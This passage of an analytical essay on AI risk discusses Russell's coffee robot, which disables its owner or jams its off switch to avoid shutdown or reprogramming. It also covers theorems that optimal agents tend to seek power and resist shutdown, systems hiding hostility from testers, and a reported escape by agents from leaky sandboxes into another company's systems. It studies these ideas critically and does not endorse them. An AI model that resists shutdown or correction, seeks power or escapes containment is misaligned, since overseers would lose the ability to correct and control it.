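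Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, similarly asked why anyone would build machines whose values differ from people's. Russell answered that people do it "all the time", citing social media software that selects whatever gets the most clicks. Bengio said the disagreement was about whether people can fix the mismatch between a machine's objective and what they actually want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 per cent probability of success, while Russell would not be. If failure meant the death of everyone alive, a 0.1 per cent chance of failure would mean about 8 million expected deaths.

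### When the robot would disable the person

A short calculation clarifies their disagreement. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't. If it leaves the person alone, she switches it off first with probability p, so its expected reward is 1 − p.

If the robot disables her, she can't switch it off, but there is a probability r that the attempt goes wrong and it delivers no coffee, perhaps because somebody else stops it. The designers may also have built in a penalty h for harming people. The expected reward is then 1 − r − h. A robot that picks the option with the higher expected reward disables the person when

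p > r + h

Suppose p is 0.02, r is 0.001 and the designers included no penalty. Leaving the person alone is worth 0.98 and disabling her is worth 0.999, so the robot disables her. If the designers set the penalty h at 0.5, disabling her is worth 0.499, so the robot leaves her alone.

Nothing in the formula represents anger, ambition or fear of death. Even if the evolutionary argument is right about where those feelings come from, the robot would still press the button in the first case. The calculation assumes that the robot looks ahead, has information about the switch and compares its options by expected reward. A machine that only follows a fixed route to the kitchen does none of this, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

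#### The risk to the robot

In Russell's example, r and h are both zero, so any chance of being switched off gives the robot a reason to attack. Zador objects that r is large in the real world. A household robot that attacked someone today would probably fail, and would certainly never be allowed to work in a kitchen again. For such a robot, r might be 0.9, so it would have no reason to attack even without a penalty.

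But r depends on how capable the machine is. A system that can plan better than the people around it, hide what it is doing and copy itself to other computers runs a smaller risk when it acts against them. Zador's objection is therefore most reassuring about weak machines, which were never the main worry. He is more convincing when he says that killing all humans would rarely be the best plan, since a machine could usually protect its goal with much less. But Russell's argument doesn't need anything so extreme, because a robot that secretly jams its off switch has already taken away people's control.

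#### The penalty

LeCun objects that designers will make h large enough. Pinker agrees, and thinks this requires only the common sense that goes into designing food processors and table saws. In a passage reposted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he also argues that a system that pursued one goal and ignored all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build one and give it power.

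A penalty for hurting people is clearly worth having, and it works in the example. But Russell doubts whether designers can get it right for everything a capable machine might do. Suppose they set h at 0.5 for disabling a person but include no penalty for jamming the off switch, because nobody thought of it. If jamming fails 0.5 per cent of the time, it is worth 0.995, so the robot prefers it to leaving the switch alone, which is worth 0.98. To keep people in control, r + h must be at least as large as p for every way of avoiding shutdown, including those the designers never imagined.

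Richard Mallah, another participant, made this point, writing that there are too many caveats to add each one to the objective. He added that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. A table saw is easier to make safe because it can hurt people in only one way and doesn't search for others. LeCun's brakes are also easier to make safe, since anyone can describe their job in a sentence.

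Russell's own suggestion was to stop giving machines objectives they treat as certain. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that people would count disabling the person as a loss of 100, and a 90 per cent chance that they would not mind. The expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10, far more than a cup of coffee is worth, so the robot leaves her alone even though nobody told it to. This helps with options the designers forgot, but only if the machine is uncertain about the right things, since a robot that is certain people don't mind a jammed switch will still jam it.

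### LeCun's other replies

LeCun also argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off. That is right for a single cup. But suppose its job is to bring 250 cups over a year, and anyone who switches it off does so before the first cup. With p = 0.02, r = 0.001 and h = 0.5, as before, leaving the person alone is worth 250 × 0.98 = 245, and disabling her is worth 250 × 0.999 − 0.5 = 249.25. The penalty of 0.5 was enough to protect her when the robot had one cup to fetch, but now it would have to be above 4.75. Many of the most valuable jobs for AI, such as managing a power grid, have no natural end.

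Another reply was that people can correct a bad objective when problems appear. LeCun pointed out that societies have long done this with laws for people and companies, and thought it would be much easier with machines because engineers can change their objectives directly. Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion.

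Russell answered that the example supported his own argument, since a company full of able engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. It supports both sides, because competent designers do choose bad objectives and can replace them afterwards. But Facebook's software could neither foresee that the engineers would change it nor interfere. A more capable system might be able to do both, and it could have a reason to. The possibility that its owners will reprogram it to fetch tea threatens the coffee robot's task as much as the off switch does, and p can stand for either.

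By the end of the exchange, LeCun thought he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective, so objectives must be open to change. He still saw little risk that anyone would accidentally build a machine that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. He wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, because nobody set up fossil fuel companies to damage the climate. Bengio worried that as systems become more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave people less time to react.

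In 2015 Pinker also relied on having "plenty of time for feedback", which he expected because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". But in 2026 the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply within months. Although progress in other areas has been slower, designers can no longer count on having decades to learn from a system's first mistakes before far more capable systems follow.

#### Physical weakness and defensive AI

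LeCun's remaining replies were about stopping a machine that had already gone wrong. He wrote that even a superintelligent machine has to obey the laws of physics and is open to physical attack, and that a virus can kill a person without being intelligent. That physical vulnerability limits a machine that depends on one building full of chips, but it matters less for software that can run in many places, because an attacker would have to find every copy.

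He also proposed building a second AI solely to neutralise the first. With similar computing power it would win "every time", he argued, because specialised machines always beat general ones. The roboticist Tony Prescott made a broader version of this argument in 2015, in *Why artificial intelligence isn’t a threat to humankind*, published by the World Economic Forum. A malevolent AI, he wrote, would have to outwit people together with all the AI loyal to them. His evidence was that the best chess players were teams of humans and computers, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little.

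Defensive AI would probably help, but "every time" is too strong. Antivirus programs specialise in stopping malicious software, and some of it still gets through. A defender has to guard every weak point because an attacker needs only one. The defensive AI also needs a good objective, so it can't solve the problem of choosing objectives. Bengio thought Russell was worried about this too, because the defenders would be armed and might themselves be misaligned. LeCun replied that they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over other AI systems.

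LeCun also suggested that a powerful AI could set the objectives for other AI systems. He compared it to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces images and the other learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio, whose laboratory invented these networks, cautioned that discriminators tend to be biased, and that if the discriminator stops learning while the other network continues, that network ends up producing one kind of output over and over. An AI trained against a fixed judge of good behaviour might similarly learn to satisfy the judge without behaving well.

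### LeCun's safeguards and his view since 2025

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, suggested giving AI "maternal instincts". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he wanted these to counter the technology's goal to "get more control". LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had proposed for years, which he calls objective-driven AI. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* describes LeCun's proposal as a system that could act only to achieve the objectives people gave it, within strict guardrails. Some guardrails would be general, such as empathy and subservience to humans, and others would be simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

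LeCun said these guardrails would be the machine's equivalent of instincts. The 2019 article had stressed that machines lack the instincts evolution gave to animals, but his reassurance now emphasized that designers have to supply the right ones.

In the coffee-robot formula, a strict guardrail is an infinite h. No amount of coffee can outweigh it, which solves the problem of the year-long job. But the guardrail can't be completely strict, because a robot that refused any risk of scalding someone would never carry coffee. A guardrail also has no effect on options it doesn't cover. The rule about the kitchen knife, for example, is easy to write but doesn't cover scissors. Empathy would cover both, but nobody knows how to write it as a rule. LeCun said in 2019 that part of the objective would have to be trainable, so that people could teach the machine good behaviour as they teach children.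 It is an open question how reliably that teaching would carry over to new situations.

His design would also remove one of his earlier reasons for confidence. He tells Manyika that he wants AI systems to have a model of the world, so that they can predict the results of their actions and search for a sequence that leads to a desired outcome. Such a system would look ahead and choose, like Russell's robot, rather than carry out its task without regard to its objective, as he said AI systems did in 2019. Its safety would depend on the guardrails. Engineers could at least inspect guardrails they had deliberately built in, which is harder with the habits a language model picks up in training.

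According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun believes that such systems would be safe by construction, and compares the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation have made very safe. But aircraft designers also learned a lot from crashes. LeCun noted in 2019 that early jetliners lost their wings. Learning from failures works as long as people survive them and can still change the design.

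LeCun has continued to play down the danger. Observer's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025) quotes him as saying that the biggest danger of AI "isn't bad behavior" but the prospect of AI mediating every digital interaction. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and had escaped because the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

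If LeCun is right, the agents had no drive to dominate anyone. But they still broke into another company's systems, so lacking that drive did not make them safe. His explanation also weakens his reply to Russell. In 2019 he thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a superintelligent machine without proper safeguards. In 2026 he calls the failures "totally preventable", yet he also says that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The agents were far from superintelligent, and better sandboxes might well have held them. Still, by LeCun's account, a leading laboratory failed to build an adequate safeguard when it had good reason to build one.

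## Harm from an indifferent machine

An agent with no drive to dominate can still do serious harm if its objective leaves out something people value, or if it needs resources that they need too. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a factory whose owner programs it to make as many bottles as possible. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, he is bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy. He wanted to make money, and the number of bottles was only a proxy objective, a measurable target that people use in place of what they actually want.

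Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation.

His most serious example was a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be extinct before the machine had enough examples. Its designers would have to use a war game, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what their country wanted, the machine might win on points but destroy the country.

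Wiener wrote that if a machine acts so quickly and irrevocably that people can't intervene before it has finished, they had better be sure that its purpose is what they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The wrong purpose is much less dangerous when people can stop the machine and try again.

### Atoms and anthills

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, gave the best-known statement of the idea. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he wrote that the AI would neither hate nor love people, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He was describing an AI that could rearrange matter atom by atom and gave no weight to the effect on people.

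Caplan (2016), an economist who disagreed with Yudkowsky about AI, quoted a later version of the argument. In it, a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would not hate anyone, but leaving people alive would have an opportunity cost, which is what one gives up by choosing one thing over another. A farmer who leaves a wood standing gives up the wheat he could grow there, so he may cut the wood down even if he doesn't dislike trees. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

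The physicist Stephen Hawking used ants to make the same point. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces his answer to a teacher who told students that AI software has no motives and merely optimises a function that people wrote. Hawking agreed that the danger "isn't malice but competence". Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if the project floods an anthill, the ants will drown.

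Like the builder who left his trench open, the engineer who floods the ants shows that serious harm does not require hostility. But the comparison does not show that a capable machine would probably treat people that way. In Hawking's example, the project requires that particular land, the engineer gives the ants no weight, and the ants can do nothing about it. If any of these details were different, the ants might survive. A builder in Britain who finds great crested newts on a site has to protect them, often at considerable expense, because enough people cared about newts to change the law. People also have an advantage over ants and newts because they build the machines and can try to influence what those machines pursue.

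A large difference in ability does not by itself cause harm. Grace points out that elephants don't rule gnats. An elephant has little use for anything a gnat needs, so the two rarely come into conflict. To judge how likely harm is, we need to know how often an indifferent machine's goal would conflict with something people need.

### When a proxy objective does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when optimising an incomplete objective is counterproductive. In its model, people care about L features of the world and want more of each, but resources are limited, so the features can't all increase forever. People give a robot an objective that includes only J of these features, where J is less than L. The robot keeps changing the world to increase its score, which eventually reaches its maximum or grows without limit.

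Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the robot's objective is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the state would not be final, because the robot could get a higher score by reducing that feature slightly and using the freed resources to increase a feature in its objective.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. Let U(s) measure how good a state s is for people, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that the state is physically possible. For any level of utility u, take all the possible states that are at least that good:

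{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

Suppose that, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states of the world with utility at least u is compact. This roughly means that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If a feature the objective leaves out can also fall low enough, a robot that fully optimises that incomplete objective will eventually leave people below u. Since this holds for every u, there is no limit to how bad the result can be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the set is not compact, a robot could maximise some incomplete objective without leaving people permanently below u.

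One example of the model is software that recommends content to users. Its designers value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100, so the highest possible sum is 20, with each amount at 5. If the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, and the other two can fall to zero, the software ends with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.07 each, the other two at zero, and a sum of 14.1. In the simulations, the sum rose at first and then fell, whichever two of the four the designers included.

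### An example with two goods

A smaller example shows why the early results can mislead people. Suppose there are 10 units of resources, which can go to two goods in amounts a and b, and the value to people is

√a + √b

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before. The machine's objective includes only a. At the start, each good has 2 units and the other 6 units are idle. The machine uses the idle units first.

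| a | b | Idle | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

Until the idle units run out, everything the machine does benefits people, and the value rises by half. After that, each new unit of a has to come from b. Moving the first unit adds 0.17 to the value and takes away 0.41, but the machine's own score still goes up.

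A company that ran a trial as far as (8, 2) would see steady improvement and might mistake this for proof that it had chosen the right objective. The machine is indifferent to b from the beginning, and the trial would show only that this indifference does no harm while resources are plentiful.

In this example, people end up slightly better off than they started, at 3.16 instead of 2.83, because √b cannot fall below zero. The example shows how a machine can push an objective too far, but it does not show the unlimited loss in the theorem. That requires b to be something whose loss nothing can make up for, such as food. If the value is ln a + ln b, it starts at 1.39, peaks at 2.77, and is down to about −4.6 when b reaches 0.001. It falls without limit as b approaches zero.

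### How much the theorem shows

The theorem applies to any method of optimisation, whatever the robot's motives. It relies on the strong assumption that the objective completely omits something people care about.

Yudkowsky argues that human value is fragile. If somebody left boredom out of an objective, the best future by that measure might be one perfect moment repeated again and again. In response, Grace doubts that modern AI systems would make this kind of mistake, which she compares to a child drawing a face from memory and forgetting the nose. Programs that learn from photographs almost always produce faces with noses. A system that learned human values equally well might get many of them slightly wrong but would be unlikely to leave one out.

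This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it is only somewhat reassuring, because values are harder to check than faces. It may take years to notice that a system gives too little weight to privacy, whereas anyone can see that a face is missing a nose.

A slight error in the reward can also have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows this with a theorem about rewards that count a useful step as valuable in itself. Suppose an agent earns 100 for finishing a project, and each project takes 1,000 days. By mistake, the reward also includes 5 for every day on which the agent has its equipment ready and does nothing else. An agent that finishes projects earns about 0.1 a day, while one that keeps its equipment ready and never does anything else earns 5 a day. The mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the real one, but the agent now earns the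 most by never finishing a project. This artificial case shows that a slight error can ruin the result, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

The theorem also assumes that the robot pushes its score as far as it will go. Real systems stop sooner, so it matters how the harm changes as a system optimises harder. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this with a simple equation:

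M = G + ξ

Goodhart's law is the saying that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that its effect depends on how common extreme errors are, where the error is the difference between an option's score on the measure and its true value. If the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution, in which extreme errors are very rare, choosing options with higher and higher scores keeps working for a long time. If extreme errors are common enough, the options with the highest scores are mostly the ones with the largest errors, and choosing them does harm.

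A head teacher who hires the candidate whose pupils got the best exam results faces the same problem. Among ordinary candidates, good results are usually a sign of good teaching, but the best results in the country may belong to a teacher who gave her pupils the answers.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for cases where extreme errors are common. Even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent of options can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

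Optimising a flawed measure does not always do harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimisation can remain useful when exceptionally good options are more common than exceptionally large errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a "benign" case in which the measure becomes less and less informative but the goal still reaches its maximum. Nobody knows which of these cases will best fit the objectives of future AI systems, so the mathematics alone does not show that harm is likely.

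### What the absence of hostility is evidence for

If indifferent machines can be dangerous, learning that a machine is not hostile should make people only somewhat more confident that it is safe. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system is hostile, a 40 per cent chance that it is indifferent and dangerous, and a 50 per cent chance that it is safe. She then learns for certain that it is not hostile. The probability that it is safe becomes

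0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.56

Suppose someone thinks a machine has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, a 40 per cent chance of being indifferent and dangerous, and a 10 per cent chance of being hostile. If she learns that it is not hostile, the first two probabilities rise to about 56 and 44 per cent, but the odds between them remain 5 to 4. The absence of hostility is therefore weak evidence of safety.

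Learning that a machine is not hostile would be stronger evidence of its safety for somebody who thought that most of the danger came from hostility. If she initially put the probability that the machine was hostile at 40 per cent, and that it was indifferent and dangerous at 10 per cent, ruling out hostility would raise the probability that it was safe from 50 to 83 per cent. But hostility was not the danger that worried Wiener and Hawking.

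To change the odds of 5 to 4, she needs an observation that is more likely if the system is safe than if it is indifferent. For example, testers could give the system a job that it can finish fastest by ruining something nobody has mentioned. Suppose a safe system would avoid the damage 90 per cent of the time and an indifferent one 30 per cent of the time. If the system avoids it, and she has already ruled out hostility, the probability that it is safe rises to

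(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.79

In practice, testers cannot be certain that a system is not hostile, only that they did not observe any hostility. If a hostile system would hide its hostility half the time, observing none raises the original 50 per cent only to about 53 per cent. If it would always hide it, observing none is no evidence. This matters because some models can recognise when people are testing them.

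Friendly behaviour is also poor evidence against indifference. Politeness usually doesn't interfere with a machine's goals, so an indifferent machine might be polite all the time. The bottle factory, for example, could have sent its owner friendly messages every day until he went bankrupt.

### Whether people could correct the objective in time

Other critics besides LeCun also expect people to correct a bad objective in time. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a version of this view that they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to this argument, before a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it get weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. They would have a chance to stop at each point. Pinker made the argument more briefly in 2019, writing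 that the way to deal with an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer is simply "don't build one".

Blake Richards and others, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, add that a superintelligence would depend on people for its electricity and chips, so it would try to preserve them, as people should preserve the plants that make their oxygen. This is a direct answer to the remark about atoms, because leaving people alive would benefit the machine as well as tying up material it could use. But the benefit would last only until machines could do the same work. Even while a machine needed people, it might still treat them badly, as people have treated the farm animals they depend on.

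#### Conditions for correction

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell support the reply more precisely. In a second version of their model, people look at the world at regular intervals, and each time they can give the robot a new objective or switch it off. If the robot might destroy things for almost no gain, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once. But if the robot is efficient, it sacrifices something its objective leaves out only when this helps with the objective. People can then keep gaining by updating the objective as the world changes, so that it covers whatever matters most to them at the moment.

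In the example with two goods, people who checked at (9, 1) would see that another unit of b was worth more to them than another unit of a. They could tell the machine to count b instead and stop it at (5, 5), where the value is 4.47, the highest possible.

This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and if it does not hinder them when they change its objective. At (8, 2), there are 2 units of b left. A machine that moves 0.1 units a day gives people 20 days to act, but one that moves 10 units a day gives them less than five hours. It also matters whether people can undo the damage, since a company can move money back to a department but nobody can bring back an extinct species.

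Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that leaves every unmentioned feature unchanged, so any gain in its score is a real gain for people. They warn that such a robot would be hard to build because it would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

#### Knowing when to intervene

People also need to know that something is wrong, because a working off switch is useless if they don't know when to use it. Wiener compared people without this knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but cannot stand up because he doesn't know what position his body is in.

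Designers often leave something out of an objective because it is hard to measure. In the example of recommended content, revenue is easy to measure, but community well-being is extremely hard. This also makes a fall in well-being hard to notice, so the damage that most needs correcting may be the last that anyone notices. Tests before release may not help much. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate recommendations that gradually change what a user likes, and warn that tests on a fixed set of data would miss the resulting harm.

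An organisation may be slow to admit a problem even when somebody notices it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that their paper stalled while one of them worked at Google, because it named YouTube among the platforms that optimise for engagement. They say some of the main reviewers were content for it to criticise other companies' platforms for the same thing.

#### Corporations and superintelligent machines

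Grace finds a reason for optimism in large corporations, which can do far more than any one person, seek power, and have goals that only partly match what people want. They cause real problems, but people have kept those problems more or less under control. An argument that any powerful system with imperfect goals will destroy humanity would wrongly imply that corporations will too.

An obvious answer is that corporations are made of people, who work at human speed and can refuse orders or warn the public. Grace considers this answer and says the argument for danger must then mention such differences. She is right, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions help show which differences matter. Imperfect goals are much more dangerous in a system that acts faster than people can respond, or that can stop them from responding.

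Swoboda and colleagues think most of the checkpoints would fail against a superintelligence. They argue that it would expect people to try to switch it off, and could copy itself or become so deeply embedded in power grids and financial networks that shutting it down would do great damage. They see more promise in the checkpoint that comes before anyone builds such a system. But people would have to recognise that the system was dangerous, and competing developers would have to agree not to build it. When the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

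They object to the later checkpoints on the assumption that the machine would resist. The bottle factory did not resist, and its owner could have switched it off at any time if he had known he should. An indifferent machine would interfere only if it gained something by doing so, as the coffee robot did.

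## Whether most goals give a reason to seek power

The coffee robot disabled its owner because it could not fetch coffee if it was switched off. If the same reasoning applies to a machine that plays chess or calculates the digits of π, indifferent machines would often gain something by resisting people. But if it applies only to a few unusual goals, designers could avoid those goals.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a very wide range of goals would give a machine a reason to seek power. He thought even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special care. As the philosopher Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence*, Omohundro expected an intelligent machine to want to survive, keep its present desires, improve itself and acquire resources, even if nobody knew anything about its final goals.

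Nick Bostrom gave the thesis of instrumental convergence its standard form in 2012. He wrote that reaching certain instrumental goals "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list of these goals resembles Omohundro's but adds better technology. A machine whose only goal is to calculate π could use more computers. It also has a reason to keep that goal from being changed, just as the coffee robot had a reason to stop its owners from reprogramming it to fetch tea.

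Later writers group most of these instrumental goals under power, the ability to influence what happens. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that a machine that survives has at least some power to pursue its goals, while a destroyed one has none. Resources and information add to that power.

### A theorem about most goals

LeCun, Zador and Pinker suspect that people who expect machines to seek power are projecting human ambition onto them. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They use a Markov decision process, the kind of model Russell used to describe the coffee robot. A reward function gives a number to every state the machine could be in, and an optimal policy is a plan that earns the most reward. Turner and colleagues hold the machine's surroundings fixed and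 ask which choices are optimal for most reward functions.

Suppose that switching off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the machine choose any one of k other outcomes and remain there. The machine cares only about its average reward in the long run. Now draw a reward for each outcome at random, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Each of the k + 1 outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, so

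P(staying on is best) = k / (k + 1)

If shutdown and staying on each lead to one possible outcome, the probability that staying on is best for the machine's goal is 50 per cent. It rises to 90 per cent if staying on leaves nine outcomes open, and to 99 per cent if it leaves 99. Staying on is usually best even though nobody has given the machine a wish to survive, because the outcome it prefers is more likely to be one of the many that staying on allows than the single one that follows shutdown.

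The theorem does not require the rewards to be independent. It applies to any set of rewards and concerns the different ways of assigning them to outcomes. If the outcomes are "off", A and B, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of these, and A or B gets it in the other four. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that at least as many assignments favour one choice as favour another. They prove that this holds if the options after the first choice include a relabelled copy of the options after the second.

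Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, measured by how well a machine could do from a given state, averaged over possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a machine that is off, which has only one possible outcome, can expect 0.5. A machine that can choose between two outcomes can expect the higher of two random numbers, which averages about 0.67, and one that can choose among nine can expect 0.9. By this definition, a machine that keeps its options open is seeking power.

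"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses the video game Pac-Man as an example. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, but a player who escapes can still reach thousands of others. Under the same rules, the score could reward something else, such as sitting in one corner. For most such scores, the best long-run plan still avoids the ghost.

Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. The conjecture goes beyond the theorem, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power, in their sense, takes power away from others.

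The results also depend on assuming that the machine follows an optimal policy in a finite world that it can observe completely. The result about shutdown further assumes that the machine cares about the long run, since a machine that cared only about its next reward would have less use for later options. The model also treats "off" as a single state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers do not choose rewards by shuffling them, but think it may be hard to choose a reward function that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

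In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extended the result to many agents that do not choose optimally. He predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. One of his examples, from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, is a machine that turns the planet into computers to improve its chances of proving a mathematical conjecture. He wrote that this behavior comes from a powerful search for the plan that scores best, not from "ill will."

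Later in 2022, he warned in the online essay *Reward is not the optimization target* against assuming that trained systems try to maximise their reward. Reward is a signal that training uses to adjust a system, and the system need not come to want it. A child who gets sweets for practising the piano may come to love music, or to hate it, and need not spend her life looking for sweets. To apply the theorem to a trained system, one has to know what goals the training produced and whether the system pursues them near-optimally.

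### Carlsmith's argument and Thorstad's three claims

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built the thesis into a longer argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates it as six claims about what will be true by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
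3. It will be much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth claims. If power helps with nearly every goal, misaligned agents have a reason to seek it, and designers will struggle to find useful goals that power would not help achieve.

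Thorstad objects that people use "instrumental convergence" for three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will therefore pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Bostrom moves from the first claim to the second in one sentence, and Carlsmith's argument depends on the third.

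Thorstad illustrates the difference with his own attitude to money. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people who want money and influence want to rule the world, and most would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

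This is a good objection to inferring what an agent will do from what would be useful to it. But an indifferent machine lacks the values that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. If it could rob the bank safely and had a use for the money, it would need some other reason not to. Thorstad argues that someone still has to show that future machines will be this unconcerned about people, which does not follow from the usefulness of money.

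Misalignment alone does not show that a machine would seek power. Thorstad notes that a machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow governments. He suggests that misalignment would be serious enough if a machine gave far too little weight to people losing power, or if it valued its own goal so highly that enough progress toward that goal would outweigh the loss.

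A machine can give considerable weight to people and still be dangerous if the value it places on something else has no limit. Suppose it counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of a million and each paperclip as a gain of one. It would accept the loss to make two million more paperclips. If the total value it placed on paperclips instead levelled off at a thousand, no number of them would outweigh the loss.

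Thorstad accepts that training often produces slightly wrong goals, but he doubts that the errors will be this large, partly because language models already grasp a good deal of morality. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, also concede that an AI could want some power without seeking human extinction. They compare such an AI to a country that seeks power without obliterating its competitors, perhaps because it gives at least modest weight to the people who live in them.

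### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

Thorstad also argues that the theorem suggests, at most, that a machine would resist shutdown. That would matter if the machine were already trying to disempower humanity, but the theorem does not show that it would try. Turner and colleagues define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even a machine that wanted to save the whales would seek it.

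However, resisting shutdown is more serious than this objection suggests. A machine that resisted shutdown to save whales would leave people unable to correct it if its plans turned out to harm them, just as a coffee robot that jammed its off switch would.

Thorstad also objects to how the theorem counts outcomes. He imagines designers replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. A machine that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move freely between states where it does things like count sheep. If there are 91 outcomes in Dreamland and nine outside it, the counting argument gives a 91 per cent chance that a random reward function favours Dreamland.

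Having only one "off" state is good evidence that a machine would avoid it only if counting states is a good guide to behaviour. But in that case, people could also make dangerous machines harmless by offering them plenty of sheep to count. A defender of the theorem could reply that a machine built for useful work would care more about differences in the outside world than about differences between sheep. That seems likely, but it assumes something about the machine's goals, which the counting was supposed to make unnecessary.

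Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Faced with an old woman who wants to cross the road, he could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. If the values he gives these four outcomes were shuffled, a crime would rank highest in three quarters of the possible arrangements. This doesn't mean that he was lucky to be helpful, or that thinking of ten more crimes would make him more dangerous. Neither his upbringing nor a machine's training selects values at random.

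#### Goals that fit the training

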